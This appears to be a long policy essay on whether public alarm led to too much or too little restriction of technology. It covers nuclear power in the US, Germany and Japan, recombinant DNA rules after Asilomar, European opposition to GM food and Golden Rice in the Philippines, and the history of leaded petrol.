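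In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, the only candidate site for a nuclear waste repository, although Nevada had no nuclear power stations. Two years later the state made it illegal to store such waste there, and the governor told officials to disregard federal applications for permits. A federal court eventually forced them to comply. The share of Nevadans who said they would vote against the site rose from 69% in 1989 to 80% in 1991. Slovic and colleagues asked 3,334 people what came to mind when they thought of an underground nuclear waste repository. Of the 10,000 answers, 539 were "dangerous" and 37 were "safe".

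Most specialists thought they could bury the waste safely. But the public had some reason for distrust. The Department of Energy, which was to run the site, also ran the country's nuclear weapons plants, whose cleanup would cost more than $150 billion. *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Nuclear Waste* (Slovic, Layman and Flynn, 1991) found that 85–90% of Nevadans who doubted that the department would disclose accidents would vote against the site, compared with 33% of the few who strongly believed it would disclose them.

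Slovic and colleagues correctly predicted in 1991 that no national repository was likely to be feasible in the foreseeable future. Congress overrode Nevada's veto of the Yucca Mountain repository in 2002, but the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010, after the government had spent about $15 billion. The regulator's staff concluded in 2014 that the design would meet long-term safety standards, but the project remained abandoned. About 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel now sit at more than 70 sites, and taxpayers have paid utilities over $10 billion in damages because the government never collected the fuel.

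### What closing reactors cost

The best evidence that the response overshot comes from reactors that were already running. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if Germany had kept its reactors. They trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from demand, fuel prices, wind and solar output and the limits of the grid, then compared predictions with and without the closures. Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost output. The closures cost between €3 billion and €8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution.

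Their earlier working paper, Jarvis and colleagues (2020), gave a higher figure of $12 billion. An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020) put the number of extra deaths at 1,100 a year. Since deaths made up over 70% of the $12 billion, each must have been valued at nearly $8 million, so the total depends heavily on how one values a life. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), from the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet, gives 24,000 deaths by March 2026, an average of 1,600 a year over fifteen years.

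Few Germans would have noticed the harm from the nuclear phase-out. Between 2010 and 2017, wholesale electricity prices fell by about 40%, net exports rose almost tenfold, and the output of coal plants stayed roughly constant, because wind and solar power were growing so fast. The deaths came from burning coal that Germany could have avoided burning if it had kept its nuclear plants running. In 2015, 81% of residents supported the phase-out. Deschenes (2022) suggests in *Out of phase* that people can easily picture a nuclear accident but can't trace a death from air pollution to a particular chimney.

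The closures also removed some risk of an accident, and we can use the formula from the first section to estimate how large that risk had to be to justify them. Suppose an accident would cost €200 billion, roughly what the Japanese government expected Fukushima to cost. At the low estimate of €3 billion a year, closing the reactors was worthwhile only if together they had at least a 1.5% chance of such an accident each year. For ten reactors, that is one accident per 670 or so reactor-years. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,000 reactor-years, with two accidents that spread large amounts of radiation, or one per 7,000, so German reactors would have had to be about ten times as dangerous as the world average.

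Whether Germany's reactor closures were an overrestriction depends on the worst case. If a meltdown upwind of a large city could cost €2 trillion, the threshold would drop to one accident in about 6,700 years, close to the historical rate. The closures still look like an overrestriction because German reactors had much better containment than Chernobyl's and faced no tsunamis, but someone who assumes a costlier accident could disagree without making an arithmetic error.

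Japan replaced its nuclear power with imported fuel, and electricity prices rose. In *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) asked whether people had died because they could not afford to keep warm. They used monthly data from 2007 to 2014 for 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. Prices had risen at different times and by different amounts in each region, which let them separate the effect of price from the effects of the season and the economy. When prices rose by 10%, households used about 3% less electricity a month or two later. Hours below freezing were also more deadly when electricity was expensive, mainly because of heart disease and strokes, but mild weather was not.

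From this they calculated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014, or over 4,500 when scaled up to the whole country. For comparison, they cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around Fukushima and a projected 130 from radiation.

Two cautions apply. The estimate for the cities is slightly below the 1,362 deaths from the accident and evacuation together, so the claim that the shutdown killed more people rests on the national figure, which assumes that the rest of Japan has the same weather and habits. Also, prices rose where there had been little or no nuclear power to lose:

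| Region | Nuclear share of electricity, 2010 | Price rise, January 2011 to December 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Hokkaido | 44% | 33% |
| Kansai | 44% | 29% |
| Tokyo | 28% | 38% |
| Chugoku | 3% | 15% |
| Okinawa | 0% | 14% |

Oil passed $100 a barrel in 2012, which probably explains some of the increase everywhere. The shutdown may therefore have caused well under 4,500 deaths. That toll would still be large compared with the harm from radiation. Most deaths from the accident came from the evacuation, which was a response to the danger.

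### Why reactors became expensive

Public alarm may not have been the main reason American utilities stopped building reactors. In the early 1970s they ordered reactors to meet growth in demand that never came. *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) points out that 40% of American cancellations came before the Three Mile Island accident. It accepts that the accident raised costs but argues that the industry was already in trouble.

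They were replying to *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016). Earlier work had focused on the United States and France, where each generation of reactors cost more than the last, and many people had concluded that nuclear power was bound to become more expensive. Lovering and colleagues collected the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that the United States was the outlier, and that costs had risen much more gently in most of the other countries and had fallen steadily in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and runs all the reactors. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, by Pielke, notes that American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s similar ones routinely took 150 to 200.

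Strict regulation is a plausible cause of high construction costs, but it did not affect every plant equally. St. Lucie 2, in Florida, was under construction when Three Mile Island melted down. According to the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear think tank where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, it took six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt. Some plants cost more than three times as much.

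Koomey and colleagues have two main objections. The first is that South Korea's figures come from its own utility, and no independent body has audited them. Without South Korea, they argue, the data show costs rising almost everywhere since the 1970s. The second is that Lovering and colleagues used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. Interest matters a great deal when construction is slow. If a utility borrows $5 billion at 8%, in equal amounts at the end of each year, it owes about $6.1 billion when a six-year project ends and $8.6 billion when a fourteen-year one does. Including interest makes the rise in costs look worse, but it also captures more of what alarm cost, because some of the delay came from new rules and lawsuits.

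A second critique, *Cost overruns and financial risk in the construction of nuclear power reactors*, argued that the data had been chosen selectively. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that their critics had confused whether reactors become more expensive over time with whether each one costs more than its builders forecast. Both can happen, and investors have reason to care about the second.

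*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examines why American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. For one standard design, 72% of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Official records from the time list several causes, including a growing number of safety rules, builders' reactions to them, work redone when requirements changed, and low morale. Workers interviewed at the sites were idle or unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they were waiting for tools or materials or another crew was in the way.

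Eash-Gates and colleagues then examined the plant's steel and concrete containment building, whose cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attribute about 30% of that increase directly to safety staff and procedures interfering with the work. Regulation's true share could be higher, since rules may also have prompted redesigns and lowered morale, effects the researchers say are hard to separate. The containment building may not be typical, as its direct costs were only 3–4% of the cost of a plant. Crews' speed in installing steel and concrete dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, which fits the view that Three Mile Island made a difference. But decades after the panic, crews at two recent projects in Georgia and South Carolina placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than industry guidelines assume.

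Public alarm probably made American reactors slower and more expensive to build, in an industry that was already losing customers and managing its projects badly. Nobody knows how many more reactors the country would have built without the alarm. This doesn't weaken the case against the closures in Germany and Japan, because those countries had already paid for their reactors, and existing reactors are cheap to run.

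### How long the stigma lasted

American opinion of nuclear power had recovered within fifteen years of the Three Mile Island accident. In 1994, 57% of Americans favoured using nuclear energy, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025), and support reached 62% in 2010. Supporters still outnumbered opponents in 2015, four years after Fukushima. Gallup found majority opposition only in 2016, when fuel was cheap. Opinion was evenly divided in 2019 and 2022, then support rose to 55% in 2023 and 61% in 2025.

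A power station nearby is another matter. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 53% of Americans would oppose one in their area and 45% would favour it. Even that is a softening, since opponents led by 13 to 29 points in polls between 2001 and 2007. Two-thirds of women were opposed, compared with 38% of men. (Americans were more hostile still to AI data centres, which Gallup found seven in ten would oppose in their area.)

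Recent polling poorly fits the common explanation that worry about energy drove the recovery in support for nuclear power. Bisconti Research (2026), a firm that specialises in nuclear opinion, says support has historically been highest when such worry is high. But in 2022, 47% of Americans worried a great deal about the cost and supply of energy, and opinion on nuclear power was split. By 2025, only 35% worried that much, and support had jumped. Climate change and technology companies' electricity needs may have contributed more, though nobody has shown how much. Better knowledge is an unlikely cause, because Bisconti found that Americans felt less well informed about nuclear energy in 2026 than a year earlier, yet viewed it more favourably.

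Regulation changed much later than public opinion. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to license reactors more efficiently and to stop limiting nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to decide on applications for new reactors within eighteen months and to reconsider both the linear no-threshold model and the "as low as reasonably achievable" standard, with final rules due by November 2026. Some former heads of the commission warned that political pressure could undermine its independence. A hasty correction could also go too far. Three Mile Island's undamaged reactor closed in 2019 because it was losing money, but in 2024 its owner agreed to restart it to supply Microsoft.

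In Japan, public opinion took about twelve years after the Fukushima disaster to swing in favour of restarting reactors. The first reactor restarted in 2015 against the wishes of much of the public. The newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* first found a majority in favour of restarts in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up fuel prices. In January 2026 Tokyo Electric, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, started up a reactor for the first time since the disaster. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in 2025, twenty-two years after passing it, and the Swiss government proposed lifting a ban on new plants that voters had approved in 2017.

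German opinion turned as well, but too late to save the reactors. When the last three closed in April 2023, a few months behind schedule, 59% of respondents in a poll for the broadcaster ARD said closing them was the wrong decision. Reopening them would have required new fuel, new staff, a new law and willing owners, but the owners had already begun dismantling them. In October 2025 demolition crews blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, once the country's most powerful nuclear plant.

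## Genetic engineering in laboratories and in food

Restrictions on nuclear power lasted for decades in several countries. Some restrictions on genetic engineering have also lasted, but others were soon dropped. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own experiments because they feared starting an epidemic. They accepted strict rules, then dropped most of them within about eight years. In the 1990s, Europeans turned against food made with the same basic technique, and most of the rules that followed are still in force.

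The comparison is imperfect because laboratory bacteria are meant to stay contained, whereas crops grow in the open and people eat them. But both responses concerned the same science, which makes it easier to see what else differed.

### Scientists pause their own work

Genetic engineers join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put off inserting the DNA. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found an easy way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, so the decision whether to do such experiments no longer lay with a handful of laboratories.

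In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other was adding DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. They admitted that the danger was a matter of judgement and that hardly any data existed. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

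In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace the moratorium. They agreed to let most experiments resume, with precautions that matched the suspected danger of each. Some precautions were physical, such as filters and airlocks, and others were biological, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, turned this plan into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from an ordinary bench (P1) to a sealed laboratory (P4), and banned a few kinds of experiment, including any deliberate release of an engineered organism.

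The scientists at the meeting worried about accidents, and its organisers left biological weapons off the agenda. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make germs resistant to antibiotics, which should have frightened the scientists more than accidents did.

Outsiders soon asked why scientists should decide for everyone. When Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held hearings in the summer of 1976 and warned that the researchers might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council halted the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents, most of them not scientists, to investigate. Its members included a nun, a nurse and a structural engineer. After months of testimony, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines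 with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

### How the laboratory rules loosened

Researchers then tested the danger that had prompted the pause. The laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, had spent decades in culture. When volunteers swallowed it, it disappeared from their guts within days. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into a germ that could cause an epidemic.

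Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues at the NIH ran the most direct test. In a maximum-containment laboratory, they put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. In 1979 they reported that mice that swallowed the bacteria did not become infected. Even when injected, the engineered material was far less infectious than the virus itself.

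Results like these mattered more because the NIH could act on them. It had a standing committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, and could revise the guidelines on the committee's advice without a new law. Congress considered more than a dozen bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. The first major relaxation came in December 1978, when the government also gave people from outside science more seats on the committee. After further revisions in 1980 and 1982, most experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice.

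By then the technique had also produced something people wanted, a new source of insulin. Diabetics had relied on insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. In 1978 Genentech and its partners made human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it in 1982.

The race to make insulin also showed how the rules burdened research. Genentech's partners built the gene from chemicals, and the guidelines were more lenient toward synthetic DNA than toward DNA taken from human cells. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard used human DNA, which required P4 containment, so it had to take its experiment to Porton Down, a British military laboratory. There the researchers found that they had contaminated their samples with rat DNA, and they went home without a result.

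The historian Susan Wright questioned whether the evidence alone loosened the rules. In *Molecular Biology or Molecular Politics?* (1986), she argued that the specialists at Falmouth had answered a narrow question, whether K-12 could cause an epidemic, and that biologists eager to head off legislation presented the answer as if it applied to the whole field. Other hosts, and other harms such as illness among laboratory workers, received less attention. The order of events gives her argument some support, since the rules began to loosen before the polyoma results were published. But fifty years of experiments in thousands of laboratories have not produced the epidemic that Berg and Pollack discussed.

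James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon called the pause a mistake. That judgment seems too harsh. The pause held up two classes of experiment for seven months, when nobody could say how likely an epidemic was or how many people it might kill. Under the formula from the first section, even a very low probability of harm would justify such a limited precaution. The guidelines burdened research more than the pause did, and would have been an overrestriction if they had stayed as strict as they were in 1976.

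### Europe turns against GM food

In February 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes. The tins were clearly labelled as GM, were better value than ordinary purée, and outsold it for a while. European rejection of GM food was therefore not inevitable.

In late 1996 American ships brought the next product, soybeans that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller, Roundup. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, so food companies couldn't tell shoppers which products contained them. The timing was bad, because the British government had admitted in March that mad cow disease had probably spread to people. Then, in February 1997, the birth of Dolly, the first sheep cloned from an adult animal, became news. Neither event had anything to do with soybeans, but between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46% to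 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

The protests were mostly small and theatrical, which is one reason some campaigners against AI now study them. Shops gave way before governments did. The British frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own products in 1998, and the large supermarkets followed within about a year. In August 1998 the biochemist Arpad Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, judged the experiment flawed in 1999, but by then newspapers were writing about "Frankenstein food".

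National governments could block the technology too. Austria banned an insect-resistant maize within weeks of its approval by the European Union (EU) in 1997. After 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM crops. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up further approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. Together they had 30 of the 87 votes in the Council of Ministers, and approval needed 62, so the other ten countries could not outvote them.

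Europe's 2003 rules require a label on any food with an ingredient that is more than 0.9% GM. Highly refined oil from GM soybeans needs a label even if no test can tell it from ordinary oil, but meat and milk from animals raised on GM feed do not. Europe therefore imports millions of tonnes of GM soybeans a year for its livestock, and few shoppers know it.

Approvals resumed in 2004, mainly for imports. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled on a complaint from the United States, Canada and Argentina. It found that the moratorium had caused undue delay and that the national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. Growing GM crops was still almost impossible. One American company applied in 2001 to sell an insect-resistant maize for planting, and the EU's food safety authority found it safe. When ministers voted in 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed it, too few for a formal rejection,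 and the European Commission never approved it. A 2015 law let countries ban GM crops without citing any risk, and 17 countries and parts of two others did so. Europe now grows less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops, almost all of it one type of maize in Spain and Portugal, compared with more than 70 million hectares in the United States.

### What the safety evidence leaves open

The fullest review of the evidence is *Genetically Engineered Crops*, which the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published in 2016. A committee of 20 read more than 900 studies and found no substantiated evidence that food from GM crops was riskier than food from conventional ones. The committee looked at feeding trials in animals, many of which were small. It also compared rates of cancer, obesity, kidney disease, coeliac disease, autism and food allergy in North America, where people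 had eaten GM food since the mid-1990s, with rates in western Europe, where they had eaten very little. The trends showed no sign of harm from GM food. A comparison of whole populations could miss a small effect, but it would probably have shown a large one.

Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher who had served on the Cambridge board in 1976, and Tim Schwab reported in 2017 that six of the 20 members had financial ties to the industry, such as patents or research money, that the review did not disclose. The Academies disputed this. The finding is a fair reason for distrust, but a 2010 review of 25 years of research funded by the European Commission had reached much the same conclusion as the Academies, and Europe had less to gain from it.

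But the committee found no evidence that GM crops had sped up the growth of American yields. It also called the spread of glyphosate-resistant weeds a major agricultural problem. Farmers had sprayed glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, on the same fields year after year.

Some of the critics' best evidence concerns pesticides, though it varies by crop. Edward Perry and colleagues followed thousands of American farmers from 1998 to 2011 and found that those who planted herbicide-tolerant soybeans used 28% more herbicide than those who didn't, while those who planted insect-resistant maize used 11% less insecticide. British researchers tested the effect on wildlife by splitting about 60 fields of each of several crops into a GM half and a conventional half. They reported in 2003 that GM beet and spring oilseed rape left fewer weeds than the conventional crops, and so less food for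 insects and birds. GM maize was better for wildlife than conventional maize, but only because farmers were using an especially harsh weedkiller on the conventional half.

Other objections have little to do with food safety. Two companies, Bayer and Corteva, supplied the seed for about seven in ten acres of American maize between 2018 and 2020. Farmers who buy patented seed usually aren't allowed to save seed from the harvest to plant the next year. A shopper may also want to know how a company made a food, and may refuse it for reasons that toxicology can't address.

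These objections support some rules better than others. Unlike a ban, a label lets shoppers decide whether to buy the product. Limits on herbicides would protect wildlife whatever the crop, including herbicide-tolerant varieties bred without genetic engineering. Patent and competition law could deal with the seed companies. The critics can reply that pollen drifts between farms, so one farmer's choice affects the neighbours, and that governments have seldom enforced competition law vigorously against seed companies. A ban may have been the only measure the critics could get, but it restricted helpful uses along with harmful ones.

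### Golden Rice and the cost of delay

Europe is rich enough that going without GM crops has cost its consumers little. The harm to the environment may be greater. Emma Kovak, Dan Blaustein-Rejto and Matin Qaim estimated in 2022 that if Europe grew GM crops as widely as the United States, global emissions would fall by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, equal to about 7.5% of the emissions from European farming. Most of that reduction depends on the assumption that higher European yields would spare forests elsewhere, which is plausible but hard to check.

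The most serious accusation concerns Golden Rice, which two European scientists, Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, announced in 2000. They had added genes that make the grain produce beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency can blind children and weakens their defences against infection. In 2016 more than 100 Nobel laureates called on Greenpeace to end its campaign against the rice.

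In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman tried to estimate the harm done by delaying the crop's approval. Their model treats approval as a step that a government can't easily undo and can put off while it learns more. The benefits therefore have to exceed the costs that officials perceive, including political ones, by a margin. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that the perceived costs must have been at least $199 million a year for India to keep waiting. They estimated that ten years' delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life. Over the decade, that is roughly $1,400 of perceived cost for every year of life lost.

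The weakest assumption is that Golden Rice was ready in 2002. That year's version contained so little beta carotene that Greenpeace could fairly mock it. In 2005 researchers announced a version with up to 23 times as much. Breeders then had to cross it into varieties that farmers would plant, and they abandoned their leading candidate around 2014 because it yielded too little. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover have argued that such problems caused more of the delay than activists did. In the Philippines, the country furthest ahead, the developers did not apply for approval until 2017. If the rice could not have reached Indian farmers before 2010, most of the 1.4 million years drop out of the estimate.

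Potrykus blamed regulation for much of the slow progress, because rules written for a suspected danger made every step of the research slower and more expensive. Vandals also destroyed a field trial in the Philippines in 2013. Both sides may be partly right, and nobody has a good way to measure how much of the delay each side's explanation accounts for.

The number of deaths that vitamin A prevents is also uncertain. Older trials of vitamin A capsules suggested that they cut child deaths by about a quarter. A trial with a million children in northern India, published in 2013, found a reduction of only 4%, small enough to be due to chance. On the other hand, Wesseler and Zilberman's estimate does not depend on everybody eating Golden Rice. Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim calculated in 2006 that the rice could remove between 9% and 59% of the harm that vitamin A deficiency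 does in India, depending on how many people ate it. Wesseler and Zilberman's figure works out at roughly 6%.

The opposition very probably caused deaths, though possibly far fewer than the number campaigners for the rice quote. Such figures are imprecise. In a later study of other crops, for example, Wesseler, Zilberman and two colleagues estimated that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting GM maize in 2006.

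### The Philippine courts

Philippine regulators cleared Golden Rice for commercial planting in July 2021, which no other country had done. Regulators in Australia and New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged it safe to eat, according to the Philippine Rice Research Institute (PhilRice), which developed the local variety. *Pilot deployment of beta carotene-enriched rice (Golden Rice) in the Philippines* (2026) reports that 15.5% of Filipino children under five, about 2 million, lack vitamin A, and that the share has barely improved in a decade despite capsules and fortified food. One cup of the cooked rice could supply 30–50% of a young child's average vitamin A requirement.

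In October 2022, Greenpeace, the farmers' network MASIPAG and others petitioned for a writ of kalikasan, a court remedy that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permits for Golden Rice and for an eggplant that makes its own insecticide. The ban would last until government agencies submitted proof that the crops were safe and met every legal requirement, Rappler reported. The court amended its decision that August but kept the ban, citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the effects, according to the Inquirer.

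That standard is very hard to meet, because no experiment gives full certainty. The scientists at Asilomar also started from uncertainty, but they set levels of precaution and could move an experiment to a lower level as results came in.

Philippine courts had ruled on the eggplant before. According to the Philippine Court of Appeals' 2024 decision, the Supreme Court permanently stopped field trials of it in December 2015 and struck down the national rules on GM crops. Seven months later the Supreme Court set its own ruling aside because the trials had already finished. Bangladesh has grown a similar eggplant since 2014. In a randomised trial there with about 1,200 farmers, those who planted it harvested more and spent over a third less on pesticides. That suggests the Philippine ban costs money and increases farmers' exposure to chemicals.

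PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the ban was still in force while the court reviewed it, and that even government projects to support the two crops had stopped. Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026) mentions Supreme Court rulings that exposed flaws in the biosafety rules but gives no dates for them.

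In April 2026 the regulators approved another GM crop from PhilRice, a rice with extra iron and zinc that is meant to reduce stunting and anaemia in children. The MASIPAG network wants them to suspend the approval. It argues that corporations will end up owning the seed, that farmers will fall into debt, and that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages. The first objection fits this rice poorly because public institutes developed it. The third is partly true, but people can be both poor and short of iron, and a government can still raise wages while farmers grow better rice.

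Critics do have reason to watch the industry's influence. Philippine courts decide cases about the industry's products, and ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a two-day event on biotechnology for members of the country's judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court. ISAAA, which promotes GM crops, organised the event with the trade association CropLife Philippines, and had held an earlier one with Bayer's crop science company.

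### Gene editing and the new European law

Since about 2012 scientists have been able to change a plant's own genes at a chosen spot, without adding DNA from another species. The result can be identical to a plant that a breeder might have found by chance. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that gene-edited plants counted as GM under a 2001 law. The same law exempts plants that breeders create by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals, which causes far more changes to the DNA, at random places.

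This took eight years to change. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament gave final approval to a law on "new genomic techniques", the EU's name for gene editing and similar methods. According to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*, the law divides the plants into two categories. The first covers plants with a limited number of changes that could have come from conventional breeding, and once officials have verified this, the law treats them like any other plant. Plants with more complex changes fall into the second category and still need a risk assessment and an authorisation under the old GM rules.

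Parliament insisted that plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides be kept out of the first category. Toxicology alone would not explain this exclusion, at least for herbicide tolerance. But the exclusion answers the complaint about weedkillers fairly directly, and may be one reason the law passed. The reform leaves Europe without a route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

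ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that a coalition of 30 farming and food organisations welcomed the law. Opponents quoted in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. They worry about breeders because the law permits patents, although the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) says safeguards will keep seed affordable. Food from plants in the first category will not need a GM label, so shoppers lose some of the choice that the 2003 rules gave them.

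### Why one set of rules loosened and the other did not

Surveys in 1996 found that Europeans supported medical uses of genetic engineering much more than its use in food, and that people could accept some risk from a use they thought worthwhile. Genetically engineered insulin helped patients who knew they needed it. The first GM crops saved farmers time and earned money for seed companies, but they gave European shoppers no benefit to justify even a tiny risk.

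But a visible benefit did not by itself prevent opposition. The German company Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with engineered bacteria near Frankfurt. The Green Party and local residents fought the plant, and in 1989 a court halted it because Germany had no law on genetic engineering. The plant opened in 1998. Until then, German diabetics could inject the same kind of insulin from abroad. Golden Rice also met opposition despite its obvious benefit.

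Trust probably helped the scientists of the 1970s. They had raised the alarm themselves and stopped work voluntarily, so people had some reason to believe them when they later said the danger was small. Europeans heard the same reassurance about GM food from a company that had shipped its beans unlabelled and from governments that had just been wrong about the safety of beef. Still, distrust of GM food does not always lead to strict rules. About half of Americans told the Pew Research Center in 2018 that GM food was worse for health than other food, yet the United States grows more of it than any other country.

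The larger difference seems to be who could block an approval and who could change the rules afterwards. American agencies decided in 1986 to regulate GM crops under existing laws, and a worried public had few ways to stop an approval. In Europe, a few governments could block one, and a supermarket chain could make it commercially worthless. In the Philippines, opponents had to petition the courts. GM maize reached Philippine farms in the early 2000s, before opponents had won a case there, and it covered 741,000 hectares by 2025, even though the courts had stopped Golden Rice.

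Cambridge also had a veto, and used it for about seven months. Its board heard both sides, had a limited question to answer, and could attach conditions rather than simply approve or refuse. Berg's colleagues at the NIH could also loosen a rule when an experiment came out well. European officials needed Parliament and most of the member states to agree on a new law before they could loosen theirs. That law applies only two years after it enters into force, so gene-edited wheat probably won't qualify for the easier route until mid-2028.

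## Leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals

Alarm can also come too late. Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were real dangers, and both came from the same General Motors laboratory. In 1921 a team under the chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and around 1928 Midgley and colleagues developed CFCs as a safe coolant for refrigerators. A scientist warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale, but the US government took half a century to restrict it. The first warning about CFCs came in 1974, and American regulators acted within four years.

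| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| First sold | 1923 | About 1930 |
| First serious warning | 1922 | 1974 |
| First federal restriction in the US | 1973 | 1978 |
| Worldwide end | 2021 (road fuel) | 2010 (nearly all production) |

### The hearing of 1925

Knocking happens when fuel ignites too early. Adding tetraethyl lead to petrol, at a few grams of lead per gallon, prevented it. Alcohol also worked, and Midgley praised it to other engineers in 1921, but it was expensive and General Motors stood to profit much less from it. In 1924 the company and its partners set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive, and kept the word "lead" out of the name.

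In *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee describe a 1922 letter from the chemist Mansfield Clark to the US Public Health Service. Clark warned that lead dust would hang in the air of busy streets and seriously threaten public health. When the surgeon general asked about this, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments.

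In October 1924, workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate. Five died within days and another 35 had severe symptoms. At least six more had died at two other plants. Newspapers printed pictures of men in straitjackets, and New York banned leaded petrol.

The surgeon general held a conference in May 1925 that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead, said that one could control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country. Ethyl's president called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and paid consultant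 to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of sales would already have revealed any harm. A week before the conference, he had written privately that he agreed with a colleague who wanted lead kept away from the public, but feared that such restrictions would stop progress.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. In 1926 the committee found "no good grounds" for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to pay for further research. Letting sales resume was defensible given the thin evidence. The Public Health Service never did the research, which was indefensible because a study would have cost very little compared with the harm it might have prevented.

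### Manufactured doubt

For the next forty years, Ethyl and General Motors paid for all the research on the additive. Most of it came from a Cincinnati laboratory run by the toxicologist Robert Kehoe, who had spoken for the industry at the hearing.

Kehoe compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with men who had other jobs in the same plant. Both groups had lead in their bodies, so he concluded that lead was natural and could not be very harmful at that level. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in their bodies too, but also in their food and utensils.

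When the comparison group in a study has also been exposed to lead, the harm looks smaller than it is. If lead lowers the test scores of exposed workers by five points and those of supposedly unexposed workers by four, the comparison will show a loss of one point, which is easy to dismiss as chance.

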